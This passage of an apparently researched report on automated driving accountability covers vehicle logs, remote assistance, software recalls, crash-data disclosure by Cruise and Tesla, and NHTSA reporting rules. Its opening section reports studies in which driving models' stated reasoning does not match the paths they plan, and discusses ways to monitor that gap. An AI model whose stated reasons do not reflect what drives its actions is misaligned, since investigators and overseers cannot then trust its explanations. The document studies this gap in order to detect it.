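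Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text consistently omitted the object, which suggests that the text depends on the scene. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one case Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from a nudge right to a nudge left while the path stayed roughly the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reached a similar result by giving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths whenever they had either camera images or the car's recent motion. On Alpamayo-1.5, it found no measurable influence of the text, while Manalu and colleagues found a modest one, possibly because the two studies used different texts. All of these results come from research tests of planned paths, not from investigations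 of real crashes.

Developers are trying to make a model's stated reasoning match the path it drives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewarding a model during training when its own reasoning makes it more confident in its path than reasoning for a different manoeuvre would. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies checking, while the model drives, whether its path follows its stated plan. A recorder could store the result, which would be a useful warning if the two didn't match. Even if they did, the result wouldn't establish what caused the model to take that path, as AutoVLA shows.

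The written reasoning is worth storing if investigators treat it as another output to test. With the images and the exact model, they can edit the sentence from the night of the crash and see whether the path changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that a faster model may keep the benefits of training on such reasoning but lose its faithfulness. If the faster model writes nothing while driving, investigators will have only its inputs and its path.

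## Who may instruct or change an automated vehicle, and how is that recorded?

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a driverless Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The taxi set off while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

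### Reconstructing a one-word answer

The prompt combines the questions of whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A worker could answer "No" either because they took it for a city bus or because they recognised a school bus but missed the lights. The worker also didn't have to say whether the taxi may proceed. The software determined that from the answer, so investigators need to know what rule it applied.

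| What to log | What the NTSB has published | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The wording of the prompt | Which of the two facts the worker meant to deny |
| The images shown | Nothing | Whether the lights and stop arms were visible on the screen |
| The delay | The order of events, without times | Whether the worker had time to look, and whether the scene had changed |
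| The answer | "No" | Whether the worker could also have chosen "not sure" |
| The worker's authority | The worker's location | Whether the worker had the training and permission to answer this question |
| The vehicle's own estimate | Nothing | Whether the answer overruled the software or broke a tie |

The vehicle's estimate matters most for deciding what to repair. If the software estimated a 95% chance that the signals were on and the vehicle still moved off, the software gave a human's answer too much weight. If the estimate was 50%, the perception software needs work, and so does the decision to rely on one person's answer.

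Network delay probably doesn't explain the mistake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres, and stop arms stay out for much longer. The time the worker spent looking may matter more. Waymo also told the US Senate that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so the log should include requests that nobody answered and answers that arrived too late to use.

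Companies keep different records of remote assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, starts recording as soon as a remote specialist opens the assistance tool, and it attaches that person's unique user ID to the session (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, adds every proposal from a remote agent to the vehicle's log. After a session ends, it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to the agent, but it records agents' screens during their shifts for training and operational improvement. After a crash, the screen recording might be the only evidence of what the agent saw, so the company should keep it as long as it keeps the vehicle's log.

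NHTSA had already asked Waymo for many of these records in a letter sent six weeks before the Austin incident. That letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covers each time a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading or unloading. NHTSA asked for the exact software version, the time the car requested help, and all video of the remote assistance. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move. The list of facts for each incident omits who answered the car's request and what that person had permission to do. But NHTSA separately asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote assistance screen, which would cover the wording of the prompt.

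### Advice or remote driving?

The Austin case was remote assistance, because the worker supplied a fact and the ADS did the driving. Tesla has also reported a crash in Houston during remote driving. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h) (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

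This was the first crash report to NHTSA in which Tesla entered "Remote" as the driver type, although two earlier crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, had also involved remote intervention. Anyone who counted remote-driving crashes from that field alone would have found one instead of three.

In its letter to the Senate, Tesla says operators take direct control only after every other intervention has failed. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can drive at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h), though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary before an operator takes over. Operators can also issue single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a system reboot or a new destination. The speed limit is a useful safeguard, since a car at 2 mph has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph. To find out why the Houston car still hit a stump,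 an investigator would need the operator's steering and pedal inputs, the video as the operator saw it, and a record of whether the car's own obstacle detection could still stop it.

Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but one of its tools comes close to remote driving. If a car stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. This is arguably either assistance or driving, because a human chooses the movement and the ADS carries it out. Either way, a log of the actual command, including its speed, angle and duration, would be useful.

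These details came out because Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often humans help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an error rate for the humans' answers.

Companies that disclosed their one-way delays reported averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a threshold for remote assistance. It treats the variation in delays as a serious risk, but the risk depends on what the car is doing. Delay matters less when a car is stopped behind a bus than when it is moving at 10 mph and travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Delay matters most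 for Tesla because its operators can drive the car remotely, but Tesla gave no figures.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for placing half of its remote workforce in the Philippines, where agents need a local driving licence but not a US one. The worker in the January incident was in Michigan, so offshore staffing doesn't explain it, though it may be a reasonable concern about training.

All seven companies also said their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but the Austin incident gives Markey's office reason to doubt this. The assurance is easier to believe when the ADS can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, for example, the ADS can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the software presumably asked about the signals because it was unsure of them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

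### Permissions for a robotaxi fleet

Role-based permissions attach powers to a job instead of a person. The operator decides once what a remote assistant may do, then gives that role to each qualified employee and removes it when the employee changes jobs. Waymo applies a version of this by matching each request to an available agent with the right certification. Tesla narrows the role further, because its operators can connect only to a car that the company's software has assigned to them. Three other controls limit what a role can do:

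- **Two-person approval.** One person proposes an action and another must approve it, and the system refuses to let one account do both. A stolen password is then not enough to install software on every car.
- **Time-limited access.** A permission expires after a set period or at the end of a task. May Mobility applies the same idea to single commands, and its vehicles refuse expired ones, so an instruction that gets stuck in the network cannot take effect after the scene has changed.
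- **Emergency override.** A person can exceed their normal permission at once by giving a reason. The system alerts a manager, records everything and ends the access after a few minutes, and somebody reviews the case afterwards.

A fleet operator might combine them as follows. The limits are invented, except for the 2 mph, which comes from Waymo's tool. Everyone in the first three rows can also tell a car to pull over.

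| Role | Answer a question or suggest a path | Move a stopped car | Restrict where cars drive | Change software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Yes, for the assigned car | No | No | No |
| Senior responder | Yes | Yes, at up to 2 mph for five minutes | One street, for one hour | No |
| Duty safety manager | No | No | Yes, alone, but lifting a restriction takes two managers | Can approve a release or order a rollback |
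| Release engineer | No | No | No | Can propose a release |
| Update service (a program) | No | No | No | Installs only releases with both signatures |
| Police officer or firefighter at the car | No | Yes, with a control in the car | No | No |

Suppose a car stalls on a railway crossing and 2 mph is too slow to clear it. The senior responder uses the override, types "on crossing" and can drive at up to 10 mph for one minute. The log must record the responder's account, the reason, the old and new limits, every command, and when the extra permission ended. Without the limits, an investigator could not tell whether the responder had broken a rule or used a power the company had granted.

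The table doesn't cover permission to read recordings, a separate matter, though some limits overlap. For instance, Motional's remote agents can see through a car's exterior cameras but not its interior ones.

Two-person approval could also apply to risky answers. If a car has stopped for what may be a school bus and the first assistant answers "No", the system could ask a second assistant before the car moves. If each assistant made a mistake once in 100 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real rate would be higher, because both would be looking at the same dark or blurred image and reading the same ambiguous prompt. The second check would add only a few seconds to the car's wait.

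Approvals and overrides can both become formalities. A manager who approves 40 releases a month may stop reading them, and an override that responders use every day is in effect a routine permission without the limits that routine permissions have. An auditor can check for both problems by looking at how long approvers had each request open and how many overrides each team used.

### Do tight permissions slow an urgent response?

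An objection to requiring two approvers is that a stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance while its operator looks for the second. Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes cars blocking emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco, and a police officer in Austin who had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo by hand.

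As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time. If all 70 had worked on the 1,600 stalled cars and spent two minutes on each, they would have needed about 46 minutes. Adding two minutes of a second person's time for each car would have doubled that to more than an hour and a half. So the objection is right about moving stalled cars, and the table lets one trained person do that alone. But looser permissions would not shorten the first 46 minutes, which come from the number of staff. Better automatic behaviour would, and so would a control that a police officer could use at the car. Strangers might misuse such a control, so it should work only at walking pace, and the car should record who used it.

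Staff can respond to an emergency faster if they complete login checks beforehand. Tesla requires a hardware-based login check before any remote connection. If the login lasted for a whole shift and then expired, an operator could complete the check at the start and respond to each later request at once.

Permission to restrict a fleet's operations should be easier to use than permission to expand them, because a mistaken restriction usually means only lost trips and money. The exception is an abrupt order to stop, which could leave hundreds of cars in junctions, so a restriction should let cars finish or reroute their trips. Similarly, after problems around construction zones in 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee barred its cars from freeways until engineers had found and dealt with the causes, according to the company's later recall report to NHTSA (Waymo, 2026). Waymo began updating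 the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

### A software update changes the driver

A software update can change how every vehicle in a fleet drives at once, and the school-bus problem started this way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. An older feature, designed to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, had not caused the problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

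NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation that October, reports that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. None of those miles were driven on the software released in August. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman makes the general point that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Past mileage is still some evidence of how a new release will behave, because most of the code carries over, but a safety record should state how many miles each version drove.

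Waymo's report also dates each decision:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Release with the fault |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
| 22 September | First known event, found through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a fix |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Cars receive the fix in stages |
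| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Of the 56 days between the first known event and the last updated car, 38 passed before the committee's decision, six between the decision and the first updates, and 12 during the rollout. Approval was therefore not the main delay. Restricting the cars would have been quicker than repairing them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so. Koopman writes that Waymo refused.

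Staged deployment is sensible because engineers can stop if the first cars behave badly, but it meant that two versions were on the road between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, during the rollout. The date alone can't show whether the car cited that day had the old software or the new. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Austin's schools told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The first thing to check for each incident is which version that car was running.

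### Version identifiers and rollback under UN rules

Two UN Regulations, both in force since January 2021, cover this kind of change in countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them, so they did not govern Waymo's cars in Austin.

Under UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, a manufacturer must have a certified management system for finding and handling threats before it can get a vehicle type approved. The threats listed in the Regulation's annex include employees who abuse their privileges and attackers who corrupt the update process, so the Regulation covers permissions on the company's servers as well as in the car. Manufacturers must also be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks, which in practice requires logs.

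UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to identify every software version, record which vehicles an update is for, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering and keep the documentation for auditors. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires compliance with both Regulation 156 and Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity.

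The Regulation uses an identifier called an RXSWIN for software that matters to an approval, where the X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. Either an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port, or the manufacturer declares the software versions to the authority. The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only if a software update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN could run slightly different software. For an investigation, the car's log should also hold the exact build of each learned component, or a hash of it.

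The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update affects the approval, and Waymo's August release shows how hard that can be. Its engineers changed the prediction software, and the fault appeared in how the cars treated school buses. An assessment of each part separately could have missed the connection.

Regulation 156 requires a car to be able to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. The rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. Waymo's August release was such an update, and the company fixed it with new software instead of restoring the previous version.

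Rolling back the release might have removed the fault sooner, since the behaviour had not appeared before it. A rollback would also have removed the release's other improvements, and an older version may not work with newer maps or parts. NHTSA asked Waymo whether each changed component was interchangeable with earlier versions, and an operator should answer that question before a release. An operator that wants rollback as an emergency measure has to keep the old version, test it against the current maps and decide who may order a rollback. The log should record a rollback as another change of driver, with its own time, reason and approver.

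### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The news site Bot Mutiny read the filing, RQ26006. Its article *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA marked the total as confidential. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, adds that the agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

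The fix could have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the fix contained roughly 35 school weeks. About 80% of the incidents would then fall after the fix if the weekly number stayed the same, and about 56% would if the fix cut that number by two-thirds. Fleet size and the number of cities also affect the comparison, so the useful figure would be incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had.

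Still, the query gives good reason to doubt Waymo's original claim that the update had addressed the problem. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. But a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses.

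The January incident suggests one reason incidents could continue after a successful repair. The recall concerned cars that moved because their software determined that they were in the way. The taxi on 12 January, eight weeks after the rollout ended, moved after a person answered "No". Correcting the first behaviour would not prevent the second. For each later incident, NHTSA therefore needs to establish whether the car had the new software, whether it sent a request for help, and what it would have done without the answer.

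## Who may read the records?

NHTSA would have to get most of those facts from Waymo, which holds the logs. After most crashes involving automation, the manufacturer has the fullest record, and police, regulators and injured people depend on what it hands over. Regulators who met with the robotaxi company Cruise after a 2023 crash in San Francisco left without learning the worst part of what its video showed. After a 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla told a victim's family that it did not have a file its servers had received within minutes of the crash.

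### What Cruise showed, and to whom

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at a junction and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

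The most detailed account of the following days is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the car dragged the woman. Police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of that clip. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees weren't notified until 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

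| Audience | What happened on 3 October | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call; the playback stopped before the dragging and Cruise did not mention it | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Meeting with a shared screen; Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the two sides disagree about which video it played | 13 October at the latest |
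| CPUC | Phone call; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Meeting with a working connection | At the meeting |
| News media | A slowed-down clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman | Cruise never showed it to them |

The city officials noticed the second movement themselves. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise confirmed it after replaying the video as many as six times. In the other meetings, Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions, but the plan failed when the connection failed. One employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

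Cruise's own records could not settle the dispute with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer showed that he had the full video and shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but not which file he played. Cruise also logged who opened its incident database, but not who viewed the photographs showing that the car had moved. An audit log of individual files would have shown who viewed them. If Cruise had sent the DMV the video before the meeting, it would not have mattered which file the presenter played.

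The written reports were worse than the meetings, because a bad connection could not explain what they left out. NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. About an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, Cruise filed a one-day report that left out the dragging, so NHTSA already had evidence of the omission when the report arrived. In the ten-day report, which a paralegal filed without a lawyer's review, Cruise said there were no updates. Only a third report, on 3 November, described the dragging.

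### Penalties, and a disagreement about intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, which cost the company far more than any of the fines that followed. The CPUC's penalty was $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum available, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise took all 14 days the CPUC had given it to answer written questions, which explains some of the delay but not the omission from the first phone call. SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site, reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

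NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. NHTSA therefore got more data from Cruise than it routinely gets from other companies.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it met their terms. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) had already noted that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions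 at length but covered none of GM's. The firm's report is useful for its messages and timings, but its finding on intent deserves less weight than Cruise's later admission.

### Tesla and the missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

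Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed sensor video, network data and crash-recorder data into one file, a "collision snapshot", and sent it to Tesla, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2025). The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted Tesla's copy too, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Washington Post).

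About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching it on could have started an automatic software update and overwritten files marked for deletion.

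In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police, who had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The lawyers had hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who objected, and the two sides agreed on terms for him to get the data himself. He worked from a forensic copy, which preserves deleted files that the computer has not yet overwritten, and found the key data within minutes. He also found Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

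The recovered data helped both sides. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, yet it planned a path straight through the parked truck. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. At 62 mph the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds, so the software's first detection left a driver little time to react. But a driver watching the road might have seen the signs and reflectors at its end well before that.

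### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) gives Tesla's share as $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered it to repay the victims what they had spent recovering it. The dispute may still have influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) discusses the suggestions of deleted data in connection with the punitive award, whereas Tesla called the dispute an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial. The plaintiffs also attacked Autopilot's design and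 name, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million punitive award was due to the data dispute.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the award.

### Crash reports with the story removed

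In the United States, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of their crash reports from the public as confidential business information, though NHTSA still receives the full text. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla does this on almost every driver assistance report, withholding the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain (ODD). Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Because Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver assistance reports, most of the public versions don't describe what happened.

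Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news by time, city, vehicle and outcome. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two matches, both from October 2025. A Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway, and another stopped on a motorway in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports list the cars' speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as verified engaged.

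The system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so it might have stopped the car in the lane for no good reason, or the driver might have braked and switched it off. The narrative is the obvious place to explain which happened, but Tesla redacted it in both cases. Popa also reports that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's newer assistance system in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at the company's request.

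Waymo discloses more than Tesla does. NHTSA's public files include narratives of Waymo's crashes, and the company publishes its driverless mileage alongside crash counts, so outsiders can calculate crash rates. It still keeps a good deal private. It refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff help its cars, and in 2022 it won a court order that stopped the DMV from releasing parts of its permit application. The comparison with Tesla is uneven because Waymo's reports cover driverless taxis, while Lambert's figures cover driver assistance. Some details about Tesla's own robotaxis have come out, such as the tree stump in Houston.

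A narrative is only the company's account, even when readers can see all of it. Cruise's first report would have misled readers even if nothing had been redacted, because it left out the dragging.

### Legal routes to the data

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder (EDR) the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or an order from a court or similar authority to read it, except for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and anonymised traffic research. The Act relies on a federal definition of an EDR that excludes audio and video, and it does not cover copies on a manufacturer's servers. McGee could have consented to a download of his car's EDR, but the Act gave nobody a right to the snapshot Tesla had received. In San Francisco, Cruise owned the taxi, so the Act gave the injured woman no claim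 to the data either, and she would have needed a court order.

Federal investigators have stronger powers. The NTSB can inspect vehicles and issue subpoenas, while NHTSA can inspect and require companies to file reports or answer specific questions. These powers help most when investigators know which file to ask for. In its letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA specified the video, software version and request times it wanted. The Florida police investigator had the right computer but relied on Tesla's technician to read it.

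The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product a right to the data it generates. These users can also pass the data to someone else, such as an insurer or an independent expert. The right covers raw and lightly processed data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, but not information that complex proprietary software infers from that data. It therefore covers wheel speeds, but probably not the list of objects a car detected. Manufacturers can demand confidentiality terms to protect trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse access. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi is not its user, so the Act gives the cyclist no right of access.

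Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on the company responsible for the automation. The government can require that company to collect and share data, and the Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information from the government or to provide false safety information. A report like Cruise's first one could be an offence under this rule. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which was still being prepared when Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025.

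UN recorder rules mostly cover how someone can retrieve data, and leave the question of who may do so to national law. Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, makes the recorded data available subject to national and regional law. For the newer recorder, Chen and Hynd expected "authorised parties" to be able to retrieve data in a secure, standard format. A country could authorise the police and the manufacturer but not an injured person's lawyer, and the recorder would still comply.

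### Privacy and trade secrets

Crash footage can show faces, number plates and serious injuries. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, proposed a recorder that would keep data available after an event while protecting confidentiality, because much of the shared data would be sensitive. Cruise also had real privacy concerns. Interviewees recalled that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to release only four seconds of video to avoid showing the woman's injuries. But those four seconds also left out the taxi's part in causing them. Regulators could have watched the whole video without publishing it, much as aviation investigators use cockpit recordings that the public never hears.

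Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a trained model or the details of a planning algorithm, but a poor reason to withhold a sentence explaining why a car stopped in a live lane. Four large carmakers publish such sentences without obvious harm. Tesla has a better case for withholding software versions, since a rival could use them to compare how each release performs. NHTSA could replace each version number with a code, so that outsiders could see whether crashes cluster in one release without learning which release it was.

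### Four ways to open the records

Full publication would put the records online for anyone. Tiered access would give each group what its task requires. For example, the public might get a narrative, regulators the full video and logs, and a court's expert the trained model under a confidentiality order. A trusted third party would hold an independent copy and release it under set rules. Standard retrieval tools would let an authorised investigator copy data from the vehicle without the manufacturer's help.

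| Approach | Cruise, 2023 | Tesla, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The dragging would have become public at once, along with footage of the woman's injuries | The family would have had the snapshot, if Tesla had found and published it |
| Tiered access | All three regulators would have had the same file before their meetings | Police and the family would have had a right to the snapshot, but Tesla could still have replied that it had no such file |
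| Trusted third party | Regulators would not have depended on Cruise's screen or its choice of clip | A copy would have survived outside Tesla from the night of the crash |
| Standard retrieval tools | Police could have copied the full recording before releasing the car | Police could have copied the Autopilot computer in 2019, if the tool also captured deleted files |

A copy held by a third party would have helped most in the Tesla case, where the family faced a company that could not or would not find its own. It would have helped less in the Cruise case, where NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon and regulators needed to watch it themselves and compare it with the written report. For most crashes, the best arrangement seems to be tiered access, an outside copy, and a log of everyone who opens it. The narrative and basic facts should be public anyway, and publishing the rest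 would add little.

An outside store would also be risky, because it would hold street footage from thousands of cars and attract hackers. It could limit the damage from a breach by accepting only files from crashes and other serious events. The manufacturer could also encrypt each file so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the store and one by a court or regulator. The manufacturer would then have no veto over who reads the files, and a hacker who broke into the store couldn't read them.

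Retrieval tools need official backing because unofficial methods are disappearing. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its vehicles' crash data, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tighter security protects owners from thieves, but it also shuts out experts like the one who found the snapshot. A manufacturer could keep that protection and still give investigators credentials to open a crash file, provided the car logs each use.

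## Which road incidents must be reported, and what do the reports show?

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report many crashes involving automation to the agency, and the UN rules adopted in June 2026 contain a similar duty. These reports matter because nobody can request the file on a crash they do not know about. They work well for drawing attention to single crashes but are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a fleet that records its crashes thoroughly can look worse than a more dangerous fleet that does not.

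### Who reports, and how quickly

NHTSA served its first crash-reporting order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies had one calendar day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and names 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, parts suppliers and chipmakers such as Nvidia. The order does not require car owners to report crashes.

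The duty applies if the system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. It then depends on the outcome and on whether the car had driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS):

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 assistance | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user hit | Within five days | Within five days |
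| Tow-away only | No report | Within five days |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the ADS car | No report | No report |

Serious outcomes count whoever in the crash they affect, so an air bag deploying in another car is enough. If a robotaxi scrapes a post, the incident must appear in a monthly report, however little the repair costs.

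The five-day deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, including through a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not yet verified the facts. It must send an update if it later receives new information on certain points, such as injuries or whether the system was on, but it has no duty to look for that information. The update is due on the 15th of the following month, so if the company learns a fact on 1 October, NHTSA might not receive it until 15 November.

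The form covers the vehicle, the road surface, what the car hit, how the car was moving before the crash, the damage and injuries, and which system was on. It also has a free-text narrative, one of three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

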